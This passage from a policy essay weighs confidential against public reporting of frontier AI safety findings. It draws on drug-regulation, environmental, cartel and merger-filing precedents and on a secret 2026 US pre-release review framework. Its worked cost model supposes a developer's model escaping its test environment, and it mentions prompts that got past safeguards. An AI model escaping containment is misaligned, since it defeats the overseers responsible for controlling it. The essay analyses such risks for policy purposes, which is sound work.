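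This risk is real but easy to exaggerate. The judges in the tobacco case did not agree on their reasons, and a right to leave something out of a document is weaker than a promise to protect what the company hands over. A legislature could also remove most of the risk by adding a sentence stating that the redaction clause creates no expectation of secrecy under future laws. It would be easiest to add that sentence now, before developers have relied on the clause for long.

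### Opening Europe's clinical files

Medicine offers a test of what happens when a government releases files that companies had expected to stay confidential. In 2007 two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, for its trial reports on two anti-obesity drugs. The agency refused, citing the companies' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who sided with them, and in 2010 the agency began releasing such reports on request.

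In 2014 the agency decided to publish the clinical reports in new applications without waiting for a request. The policy also covers applications that the agency rejects or the company withdraws. A clinical report describes how the company ran a trial, how it analysed the data and what it found, often over thousands of pages. The agency does not publish the records of individual patients.

The company marks each passage it wants to redact as commercially confidential and explains how publishing it would harm the company's legitimate economic interests. It must also anonymise patient information and describe its method. The agency's staff then accept or reject each commercial redaction, and a company that still objects can ask the EU courts to block publication.

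The first reports appeared in October 2016, and over the following year the agency published about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. It checked the commercial redactions that companies proposed and accepted only about a quarter of them as meeting the test for confidentiality, and roughly one page in ten thousand contained one. Under SB 53, by contrast, every redaction stands until an official challenges it.

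The courts have supported this approach. PTC Therapeutics, an American drug company, argued that clinical study reports were confidential as a class. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed and held that a company must show how releasing particular passages would harm it.

The agency stopped publishing at the end of 2018, though, while it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines and vaccines from 2020, but did not resume for other new drugs until September 2023, and then only for those with new active substances. Researchers could request individual reports in the meantime. An agency under pressure can evidently postpone publication, so a legislature that wants AI safety files published should put the duty in a statute and fund the staff. The cost would be small because there are only a few frontier models a year.

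### What researchers learned

Researchers had good reason to want the full reports. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (2013), by Beate Wieseler and colleagues at a German institute that assesses medicines, compared such reports with journal articles and public trial registries. The full reports gave complete information on 86 per cent of the outcomes that mattered to patients, against 39 per cent for all the public sources combined.

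The best-known case is Tamiflu, a flu drug on which the British government spent more than £400 million, largely to stockpile it for a pandemic. Tom Jefferson and colleagues, working for the research network Cochrane, asked the manufacturer, Roche, for the full trial reports in 2009 and later asked the European agency too. Roche released the full set in 2013. Jefferson's group concluded in 2014 that the drug shortened an adult's symptoms by about 17 hours and that the trials gave no good evidence of fewer hospital admissions. The next year another group, with indirect funding from Roche, analysed data on individual patients and found fewer admissions. Publication let scientists argue about the evidence instead of the company's summary of it, though it did not settle the question.

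In 2016 Tarang Sharma and colleagues studied antidepressants using reports from the European and British regulators. They found that aggression was more than twice as common among children and adolescents taking the drugs as among those given a placebo. They had listings of individual patients' side effects for fewer than half of the 70 trials, so files can lack important data even after regulators release them.

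There is little sign that companies stayed away from Europe because of publication. The European agency recommended 82 medicines for approval in 2014, 81 in 2016 and 84 in 2018. These counts are a crude measure, because the drugs had been in development for years and few companies would give up the European market to protect a trial report. EU law specifies what an application must contain, so a company can't easily respond to publication by submitting less. Companies may have written their applications more cautiously, but there seems to be no good before-and-after comparison.

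The result should also apply to AI reports that a developer must file to enter a valuable market, provided the law specifies their contents. It is much less informative about voluntary channels, where a developer that disliked publication could stop sharing.

### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug as submitted, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. For decades the agency generally kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug. The company could describe the decision to investors and patients however it chose, within the limits of securities law.

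In a 2015 study in the medical journal BMJ, Peter Lurie and colleagues, then at the FDA, used the agency's access to compare 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases reflected only 14 per cent of the statements in the letters, and for 11 of the letters the company issued no release. Seven letters mentioned a higher death rate among patients taking the drug, but only one of the matching press releases did.

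In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters, with confidential business information removed. They concerned drugs it had since approved, and some were already in its public approval files. The 89 letters it published in September were more useful, because some concerned drugs that had never reached the market. The agency also promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. It is too early to tell whether publication has affected the number of applications, and other changes at the FDA would make any drop hard to interpret.

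A frontier developer can describe a government test selectively. If UK AISI or CAISI told a developer about ten weaknesses and the developer mentioned only the two it had fixed, its statement would be true but misleading. Publishing the official findings would prevent this without revealing the developer's code or training methods.

### The unpublished American framework

The White House has kept secret both the information developers give it and the rules for disclosing that information. President Trump's June order called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to the most capable models. On 3 August 2026 an official announced that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies,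 and three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish it (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

The public knows about the framework only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though neither condition is clearly defined. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, but *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering including them later. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them.

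The effect of one reported rule depends heavily on wording that outsiders cannot read. Under the rule, "employees" would have limited access to a model under review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the framework would restrict internal use, which most existing rules barely address. If it means government employees, the rule is an ordinary security precaution.

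Critics come from both parties. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that the public can't see the framework or the government's evaluations, and so "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" that models have to meet. The public also can't see which companies are shaping the rules. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity, sent a letter accepting that some parts of the framework might have to stay secret but calling for its standards, requirements and structure to be public.

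Smaller developers outside the meeting did not know what the government would ask of them, and some worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from larger rivals. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, so secrecy may reduce the information the government receives.

Officials gave few reasons at first. One told Axios that the fact that documents are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell reports two defences of the secrecy, national security and the fact that the document was still changing. A Semafor columnist was more sympathetic, arguing that the science of testing is so young that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", and that the government may gain an advantage in cyber operations by learning privately what new models can do.

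### Secret data, secret findings and secret rules

Separating a company's data, the government's findings and the rules makes the dispute over secrecy easier to judge. The case for secrecy is strongest for the company's data, because competitors could copy a training recipe and attackers could use an exploit.

Deciding which government findings to publish takes more care. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of system may have to wait until someone repairs the system, and the prompts that got past a safeguard may have to stay secret for longer. But officials could safely disclose that they tested a model, which broad dangers they tested for and whether they asked for changes. After the Hugging Face hack, Protect Democracy argued that researchers working on the failure could not know whether the government's review had even tested for it.

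The usual reasons for secrecy mostly don't apply to the rules themselves. The government wrote them, so they are no company's trade secret. A developer can't prepare to meet a requirement it hasn't seen, and a company excluded from early access can't show that officials applied the criteria unfairly if those criteria are secret. Officials have already shown the rules to some of the largest companies in the industry, so secrecy now mainly withholds them from smaller competitors and the public.

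The exact tests are a reasonable exception. Keeping them secret stops developers from training a model to the test and prevents a hostile government from learning which attacks worry American officials most. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". The executive order similarly classifies the benchmarking process but does not explicitly classify the framework.

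The list of trusted partners is a harder case. Publishing it would tell attackers which companies have a powerful hacking model, and might expose a developer's customers. Publishing the criteria for joining the list carries much less risk, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the government do so. It also proposes that outside research centres with security clearance check the benchmarks, because the National Security Agency now both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

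The framework's unfinished state is a weak reason to hide it. Agencies regularly publish drafts for comment, and the EU released several drafts of its Code of Practice while experts were still writing it. Officials could have published the framework with a date and a warning that it would change. If it is as thin as the Semafor columnist suggests, publishing it would also have revealed little.

The government has since made a more formal security claim. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It said it wanted the procedures and terms, not classified benchmarks. The first batch of records was 132 pages long and almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the government refused to release the framework at all, despite a September agreement with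 the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the 30 withheld records, based on the government's index. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order that the government identifies as its record on the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access.

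The government withheld the framework on three grounds. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document since then, as the rules sometimes allow even after a FOIA request, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. For Exemption 3, the government cites the 2015 cyber law, which protects threat information that companies share. It is not obvious how that law covers seven pages of the government's own procedures.

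The third ground is Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies cannot use the protection for deliberations to hide the "working law" they apply. The protection for presidential communications can extend to final documents, but in 2013 a Washington trial court refused to apply it to a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely within the government. The AI framework has circulated beyond the government, to private companies. The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not law, although after the events of June developers may not feel free to ignore it.

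Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November. The government also said that it could not separate any part of the documents for release. This claim is the hardest to accept because the June order had already disclosed the 30-day limit, the voluntary terms and the subjects the framework would cover.

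## Does confidentiality make reports more honest?

Supporters of publication want outsiders to learn what developers know. A common reply is that developers would then write down less, so the public would get less informative reports. Companies do have reason to fear publicity, but confidentiality doesn't directly change two other things they have to consider before reporting bad news: what the regulator will do with it, and whether anyone would find out if they said nothing.

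### When a company gains by reporting

Suppose a developer finds that a model has escaped its test environment, and nobody outside the company knows. If the company cares only about money, it will report the escape when:

(chance of a leak × loss from the leak) + cost of the regulator's response < chance of being found out otherwise × (penalty + other losses)

The left side is what the developer expects to lose by reporting. A leak means the report reaches the public by any route, so its chance is 100 per cent if the government publishes reports. The loss from a leak includes customers who leave and useful information that competitors gain. The regulator's response might be to delay the release, order more tests or fine the developer for the escape itself.

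The right side is the company's expected loss from staying silent. An employee, victim, competitor or journalist might reveal the escape, and the company would then owe the penalty for failing to report and suffer other losses, such as lawsuits and the distrust of officials.

In an invented example, publicity would cost the company $40 million, and the regulator's response another $10 million. If the company stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone exposes it. Exposure would bring a $1 million penalty, the maximum under California's SB 53, and $30 million in other losses. Silence therefore costs $3.1 million on average.

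| Arrangement | Cost of reporting ($ million) | Cost of silence ($ million) | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government publishes the report | 40 + 10 = 50 | 3.1 | Silence |
| Confidential channel, 5 per cent chance of a leak | 2 + 10 = 12 | 3.1 | Silence |
| Confidential channel that never leaks | 0 + 10 = 10 | 3.1 | Silence |
| 5 per cent leak chance, with a use restriction | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3.1 | Silence |
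| 5 per cent leak chance, 40 per cent chance of being found out | 12 | 12.4 | Reporting |
| 5 per cent leak chance, $100 million penalty | 12 | 13 | Reporting |
| 5 per cent leak chance, use restriction, 15 per cent chance of being found out | 4 | 4.65 | Reporting |

The confidential channel saves the company $38 million, but staying silent is still almost $9 million cheaper. Even perfect secrecy would not change the company's decision, because the regulator's response alone costs more than staying silent.

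A use restriction reduces the cost of that response. If officials could not fine the company or delay its model because of the report, the response might cost only $2 million in staff time and follow-up questions. Reporting would still cost slightly more than not reporting.

The company gains by reporting in confidence only if the chance of being found out exceeds about 39 per cent without a use restriction, or about 13 per cent with one. A modest improvement in detection can therefore matter a great deal once the company has less to lose by reporting.

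The $1 million penalty adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of silence. It would have to exceed $90 million to change the decision by itself. The draft Great American AI Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so the maximum penalty would exceed $90 million after about three months of concealment.

Confidentiality can determine whether a developer reports a problem when officials have little reason to respond harshly. If their response cost the developer $1 million, a public report would cost it $41 million and a confidential one $3 million, just less than staying silent. This case fits fairly well when a developer's model finds a flaw in somebody else's software, but usually not when the developer's own safeguards fail.

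The formula leaves out conscience and any benefit the company might get from the government's help. It also assumes that the company already knows the bad news. A company that expects bad results to harm it may decide not to run the test. A heavier penalty for concealment could make skipping the test more attractive, because a company can't conceal a problem it hasn't found.

### What officials can infer from silence

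In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how a company's silence can be evidence of bad news. Suppose each developer has a safety score that it can show or withhold but cannot fake. If officials assume that a silent developer is average, every developer with an above-average score will show it. The average among the silent developers then falls, so the best of them gains by showing its score too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score has no reason to show it. Officials should therefore assume that a silent developer has the worst possible score.

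The argument can fail if disclosure is costly, or if officials do not know whether the company has a score. Both problems arise with frontier models. A developer that reports no escapes may have had none, may not have looked, or may be hiding one. Officials could reduce this doubt by requiring developers to register important tests before running them, or to certify every quarter that they have nothing to report. Officials would notice if a registered test had no reported result, and an employee could expose a false certificate.

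Grossman and Milgrom assumed that companies could withhold facts but not invent them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) studied statements that are free to make and that nobody can check. They found that these become vaguer as the interests of speaker and listener move apart. In their standard example, adapted here to regulation, a risk is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Officials want their response to match the risk, while the company wants a somewhat weaker one.

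If the company wants a regulatory response 0.1 weaker than officials do, it can credibly tell them only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. Officials would not believe a more precise claim of low risk, because companies with higher risks would make the same claim. Once the difference between what the company and officials want reaches 0.25, officials learn nothing from the company's statements.

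Confidentiality may remove a useful check on what a company tells its regulator, and it does not bring their interests closer together. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a speaker can be more credible in public than in private when it has reason to mislead two audiences in opposite directions. For example, a developer may want customers to think its new model is unusually powerful and officials to think it is ordinary. It has to choose one account in public, but it can give officials the modest version in a confidential report without being caught, unless they compare the report with the advertising.

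Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied the effects of lowering penalties for companies and people who confess. A violator with a 10 per cent chance of paying a $1 million fine faces an expected cost of $100,000. If the law charges slightly less than that for a confession, a violator who cares only about the expected cost will confess, and breaking the rule remains almost as unattractive as before. The government saves the expense of finding violators who confess, and they pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine.

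Discounting the fine for companies that confess works well when the fine is the main consequence of confessing. In the invented example, the regulator's main response could be to delay the release, and a discount on the fine would not shorten that delay. The right discount also depends on how likely officials are to discover the violation themselves. If they never would, a company that cares only about money will not volunteer to pay any fine.

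### Antidepressant trials in two sets of files

Medicine offers unusually clear evidence that a regulator's files can contain bad news missing from the public record. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, looked at 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. For each trial, they searched for a matching journal article and compared its results on the main outcome with those in the FDA's review.

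The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published all but one of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, made the result look positive, and only three were reported as not positive. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged only 51 per cent of all the trials positive. The drugs' average effect was also about a third larger in the published articles than in the FDA's data.

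Legal requirements explain the FDA's fuller files better than confidentiality does. A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application and set out its methods in advance. It must then report the results by those methods and hand over the raw data. If the company left out a failed trial, the agency would already know about it.

The FDA also had the most power of any reader to hurt the companies, since it could refuse to approve their drugs and no use restriction stopped it from counting a failed trial against them. If fear of the regulator had controlled what companies disclosed, the FDA's files should have been at least as selective as the journals. The files were not completely secret either. Turner et al. used reviews that the FDA had posted on its website or that colleagues had obtained under FOIA.

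The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or editors had rejected them, so editors' rejections may explain some of the gap. The study also covers only drugs that the FDA approved.

A follow-up study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), helps to separate the effects of secrecy from those of compulsion. It applied the same method to 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 47 per cent of the negative trials, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs, and the exaggeration of the drugs' average effect had halved.

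The rules on public disclosure became stricter between the two groups of drugs. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered beforehand. A 2007 law required companies to register many trials publicly and led to a public database of results. Reporting therefore became more honest without any increase in confidentiality.

The new rules may not explain all of the improvement, because lawsuits and bad publicity had also made selective reporting riskier. The sample is also small, with only 15 negative trials. Six of those, including five of the same drug, were never published in a journal. Turner and colleagues add that the government has enforced the 2007 law so weakly that more than $5 billion in potential fines has gone uncollected.

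An article that reports a negative result can still mislead readers. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* combined the older trials with 31 newer ones and found 15 negative trials whose articles reported the negative result. Five of those articles had abstracts that presented the treatment as effective. An AI developer could likewise disclose a failure in a confidential report but present the result as a success in the summary.

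### Protection for companies that audit themselves

Antidepressant makers had to report, but environmental law shows what companies do when they have a choice. In the 1990s the brewer Coors investigated its own plant in Colorado and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. It told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) cites the case as one of several that led companies to demand protection.

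Many US states created an audit privilege, which keeps a company's environmental self-audit documents out of court. Many also offered immunity from penalties for violations that a company reported and corrected. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed both and adopted a narrower policy in 1995. Under that policy, a company that finds a violation through regular audits, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness, but it still owes the part equal to the money it saved by breaking the rule.

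The EPA pointed to thousands of disclosures as proof that its self-reporting policy was a success. Pfaff and colleagues compared the violations that companies reported under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to file reports or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the self-reported violations but only 17 per cent of the others. The average proposed fine was $5,674 for a self-reported violation, compared with $17,800 in the agency's administrative cases and $527,236 in its civil court cases. Of 600 violations described in an EPA newsletter, 511 came from one telephone company that had failed to notify local authorities about batteries containing acid.

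The expected fines help to explain the pattern. Let F be the full fine, x the share that the EPA forgives and p the chance that the agency finds the violation on its own. A company that reports pays (1 − x)F, while one that stays silent pays pF on average. Reporting saves the company money only if x is greater than 1 − p, whatever the size of the fine. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the EPA would have to forgive more than 90 per cent of the fine to make reporting worthwhile.

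Confidentiality probably makes companies more honest about a missing form, because they saved little by not filing it. A company that put off buying pollution equipment may have saved millions, which the EPA will still collect. Researchers could not test this difference directly because the agency's data did not separate recovered savings from the rest of the fine. The EPA's policy also excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm, so some of the worst cases could not appear among the self-reports. A large number of disclosures is therefore weak evidence that companies are disclosing what matters. A regulator that cited hundreds of reports from AI developers as a success would have to show what was in them.

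Short and Toffel (2005), in *Turning Themselves In*, studied why companies used the same federal policy. They found that a facility was more likely to report a violation if inspectors had recently visited it, if it had recently faced enforcement action, or if the EPA had singled it out for closer attention. There was some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged reporting, but none that audit privilege, the protection closest to secrecy, did. This is the most direct comparison of the three influences, and the evidence is strongest for the threat of detection.

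The result for privilege may partly reflect weak protection, since state law does not necessarily bind federal courts. Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits* describes a 2021 case in which a federal court in Texas refused to apply the state's audit privilege to a Clean Air Act lawsuit. Companies that foresaw such rulings would have had little reason to change their behaviour. Privilege also differs from a confidential disclosure channel because it mainly controls the use of documents in litigation. The result is therefore weak evidence about a well-protected federal channel for AI.

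Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, measured pollution instead of reporting. They followed industries in all fifty states from 1989 to 2003, controlling for lasting differences between them and for national trends. In their main estimates, toxic emissions were about 16 per cent lower in states that had adopted audit privilege and about 12 per cent higher in states that had granted complete immunity. When they accounted for the previous year's emissions, the estimates were about 8 per cent lower and 4.5 per cent higher, respectively.

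They attribute the rise under immunity to a loss of deterrence, since a company that can confess without penalty has less reason to prevent the violation. Kaplow and Shavell's scheme avoids this by fining violators who confess almost as much as they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. An AI law that gave developers complete immunity for any failure they reported could likewise make them careless about preventing failures.

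The two studies' seemingly inconsistent results on privilege could both be right. A company may look harder for problems if its opponents can't obtain its audit documents, then fix what it finds without telling the EPA. If so, protecting internal safety tests could make frontier models safer without leading to more reports. But other developers with the same problems would not hear about them.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies which voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. This suggests that their commitments were sincere. Regulators had moved enforcement effort away from these companies, apparently with good reason. But reducing scrutiny of companies that disclose would also give a less scrupulous company a motive to confess something minor to keep inspectors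 away from something serious.

### The race to confess to a cartel

Competition law offers a much larger reward to companies that confess. Members of a cartel secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has automatically spared the first member to confess, along with its cooperating employees, from criminal prosecution, provided that no investigation has begun and the company meets the other conditions. The remaining members face large fines, and their executives can go to prison. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year under an earlier, less generous policy to at least one a month. Short and Toffel note that many other countries have copied the approach.

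Nathan Miller examined twenty years of US cartel cases in a 2009 study. Discoveries jumped soon after the leniency policy changed and later fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Miller estimated that the policy raised the detection rate by 62 per cent and cut the rate of cartel formation by 59 per cent. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so these estimates depend on his model's assumptions.

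A cartel member can get immunity by confessing, but only if it confesses first. Because the other members also have the evidence, each risks being exposed if it waits. Secrecy matters less. A 2014 EU directive forbids courts to order the disclosure of leniency statements to people suing a cartel for damages, because lawmakers feared that companies would otherwise stop confessing. This protection makes it safer to accept immunity, but it does not show that companies would confess in return for secrecy alone.

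A developer with a dangerous test result usually has no co-conspirators, but other people may know about the result. Amazon reported a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards to the White House in June 2026, and employees, outside testers and cloud providers could also report problems. A legislature could reproduce some of the pressure of cartel leniency by reducing the penalty only if the company reports before anyone else does.

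A confidential disclosure channel would need rules on how to treat employees. In a theoretical paper on corporate crime, Angelucci and Han observe that programmes for companies that report often protect the employees involved too, but programmes for employees who report on their own are rare.

### Developers, rivals and the missing comparison

No study has yet compared what frontier developers tell governments in confidence with what they know. In the closest work, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a laboratory that has found a dangerous ability in its own AI system. A public warning helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress. The competitor may then speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely.

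A laboratory with a valuable lead loses most if a public warning makes its competitor speed up, so it has the most reason to stay silent. In one numerical example, the competitor speeds up after 61 per cent of public warnings, and 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger warn the public, compared with 28 per cent of less advanced ones.

Ding then adds a confidential channel to those who can defend against the danger, which provides two thirds as much protection as a public warning. About a third of both groups now report, either publicly or confidentially, and the competitor speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings. The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, but only from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. Without a confidential channel, a large enough reward for warning the public can increase accident risk, because the extra racing outweighs the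 extra protection.

This is a good theoretical case for confidentiality where the company mainly fears its competitors. But the model assumes that every warning is true, that the confidential channel never leaks to the competitor, and that no regulator punishes the sender. It therefore addresses whether a company speaks, not whether it describes its own failures honestly. The percentages come from numbers chosen for illustration.

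The fear seems realistic. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Public records do not show whether Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview similarly affected OpenAI's plans.

The events of 2026 are harder to interpret. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face hack but not about the RubyGems attack. The same secrecy rules would have covered both reports, so secrecy cannot explain the difference. OpenAI may have reported the Hugging Face hack because it was bigger and more likely to become public, or because of how it interpreted its legal duty. In the United States, developers saw from the controls on Anthropic's models in June how much a government's response could harm them, and no promise of confidentiality would have reduced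 that harm.

To get better evidence, Ding suggests requiring developers to give an oversight body or outside evaluator confidential logs of their safety tests, while leaving them free to issue public warnings. Researchers with access could then count the dangerous results that never led to a warning, much as Turner and colleagues counted unpublished antidepressant trials. For the comparison to work, the logs would have to include every test, each with a first entry made before the developer knew the result.

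## How can a regulator check a report that outsiders cannot read?

Anyone can check a published safety claim, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's. If a report is confidential, rivals, journalists and independent researchers can't catch its errors, so a few officials have to do all the checking.

To check reports that the public cannot read, regulators in other fields have relied on companies' internal documents, inspections, employees who come forward, and outside auditors.

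### Documents the company wrote for itself

The internal studies that merging companies must file are good evidence only if nobody edits them before filing. The US Justice Department's January 2025 complaint against the private equity firm KKR, *United States of America v. KKR & Co. Inc* (2025), covers 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. It alleges that KKR altered documents for at least eight of them, omitted required documents for at least ten, and made no filing before closing two others.

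One of these deals was the purchase of Emsi, a company that sells labour-market data. According to the complaint, a KKR partner circled a section on "Competitive Behavior" in a report and noted that it needed revising for the filing. An employee then allegedly deleted the section. KKR submitted two documents on the deal and omitted 28. Some of the omitted documents described a "two-player market" made up of Emsi and a company KKR already owned. In another deal, KKR allegedly cut 40 pages from a 48-page document. Its executives had certified the filings under penalty of perjury.

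Officials became suspicious in March 2022, when KKR's filing for a company called TalentNeuron contained only two such documents. They opened a preliminary investigation and pointed out how few there were. KKR withdrew the filing and resubmitted it with two more. One was a report that KKR had presented to its investment committee just before a committee member certified the first filing as complete. A subpoena produced three more documents, and KKR abandoned the deal.

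Officials can catch an omission without outside help if they know what a normal filing looks like. But officials had let the Emsi deal close the year before on a filing with just as few documents. By the time they investigated it, a consultant had recommended raising prices by about 20 per cent, partly because there was less competition. A frontier AI regulator would find it harder to notice an incomplete report, since it would have only a handful of developers' reports to compare.

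KKR denied wrongdoing and sued the government. Jenkins's *Antitrust* (2025) reproduces the company's statement, which blamed "inadvertent, alleged paperwork errors" and accused the department of overreach. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Record DOJ Penalty for Alleged “Systemic” HSR Violation* points out that neither antitrust agency has claimed that any of the acquisitions lessened competition. This point helps KKR defend the deals more than the filings, because the duty to file accurately applies to lawful mergers too. The alleged removal of 40 pages from a document would be hard to explain as an accident, but no court has tested the allegations.

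In August 2026 KKR agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, in a settlement that ended a related criminal investigation. The government had sought $650 million. The penalty is about 1 per cent of the value of the deals, which Claims Journal puts at more than $24.7 billion. The court approved the initial agreement on 28 August (Medina, Whittaker and Lang, 2026, *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations*). Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulation and Order* (2026), the judge can enter final judgment only after a 60-day period for public comment, and the government can withdraw until then.

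The penalty may not cost KKR anything. According to *KKR Agreed a Record $250 Million Civil Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026), KKR disclosed that outside law firms would reimburse it. That would give law firms a strong reason to check the next filing, but it would weaken the lesson for the executives who certified these filings. An AI law could forbid developers to pass such penalties on to others.

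An AI law could also make tampering easier to detect by requiring the developer to send the regulator a hash of each risk assessment on the day staff give it to whoever decides on a release. The hash would expose any later edit. The developer would also have to number its documents in sequence to reveal missing ones. But staff might respond by writing less down. A KKR employee who had omitted and altered documents told a colleague, "I've always been told less is more".

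### Misleading answers in Europe

Companies can also mislead a regulator by answering its questions falsely. In 2014 the European Commission was reviewing Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp. Facebook told the Commission, in the merger filing and in reply to a later question, that it could not reliably match people's accounts on the two services automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission investigated and found that matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this.

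In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million, less than half of the legal maximum of 1 per cent of annual turnover. Facebook said the errors in its answers were not intentional, and it cooperated with the investigation. The merger approval stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts. Any regulator that depends on confidential answers would benefit from checking whether its decision would still hold if the company were wrong.

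Facebook revealed that its claim was false when it announced a feature it had said it could not reliably build. False claims about public products often come out this way, but a false claim about a model that never leaves the company may never be discovered.

Two recent European cases also took years. In October 2026 the Commission fined the building materials company Kingspan €40 million over misleading information in a 2021 merger review, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger* (2026). The same month the Commission formally accused KKR, in a provisional finding, of giving it incorrect or misleading information about the purchase of NetCo, an Italian telephone network. Morningstar's *KKR Sent Formal Objection by EU Over Information Provided in NetCo Deal* (2026) reports that the Commission approved the deal unconditionally in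 May 2024 and began investigating in July 2025, after third parties complained.

The NetCo dispute concerns existing agreements on access to the network. Telecom operators buy that access to serve their own customers (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses US firm of misleading data in key telecom merger probe*, 2026), so they would be well placed to notice a false account of the terms. An AI company's cloud provider or data supplier could similarly recognise errors in the part of a report about its own services. A regulator could ask each company to confirm its part without showing it the rest.

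### Inspection and the generic drug scandal

The FDA's inspections and reanalysis of data did not prevent widespread fraud by generic drug makers in the 1980s.

When only a few people can read a file, bribing one of them can be enough to compromise the review. The generic drug company Mylan suspected that the FDA was favouring its competitors' applications, so it hired private detectives, who searched an FDA official's household rubbish and found evidence of gifts from drug companies. Mylan took the evidence to a House subcommittee chaired by John Dingell, which began investigating in 1988. Several FDA employees were later convicted over illegal payments or gifts.

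Investigators then found that companies had also falsified their tests. A generic company has to show that the body absorbs its copy in much the same way as the original. Two companies, Vitarine and Bolar, had passed by secretly testing the brand-name drug in place of their own. Reanalysing the figures would not necessarily have caught this, because the measurements could be genuine but taken from the wrong drug.

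The FDA responded by requiring laboratories to keep samples of the drugs used in these comparisons for at least five years after approval, so that inspectors could analyse them. In 1991 it also adopted what is now called the Application Integrity Policy, which allows it to stop reviewing the affected applications if fraud, bribery or a false statement casts doubt on a company's data. The company must then find every instance of wrongdoing, usually with help from outside consultants, and produce a plan to correct it. In 1992 Congress let the FDA bar people and companies convicted of such offences from taking part in drug applications.

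### How Ranbaxy's data came to light

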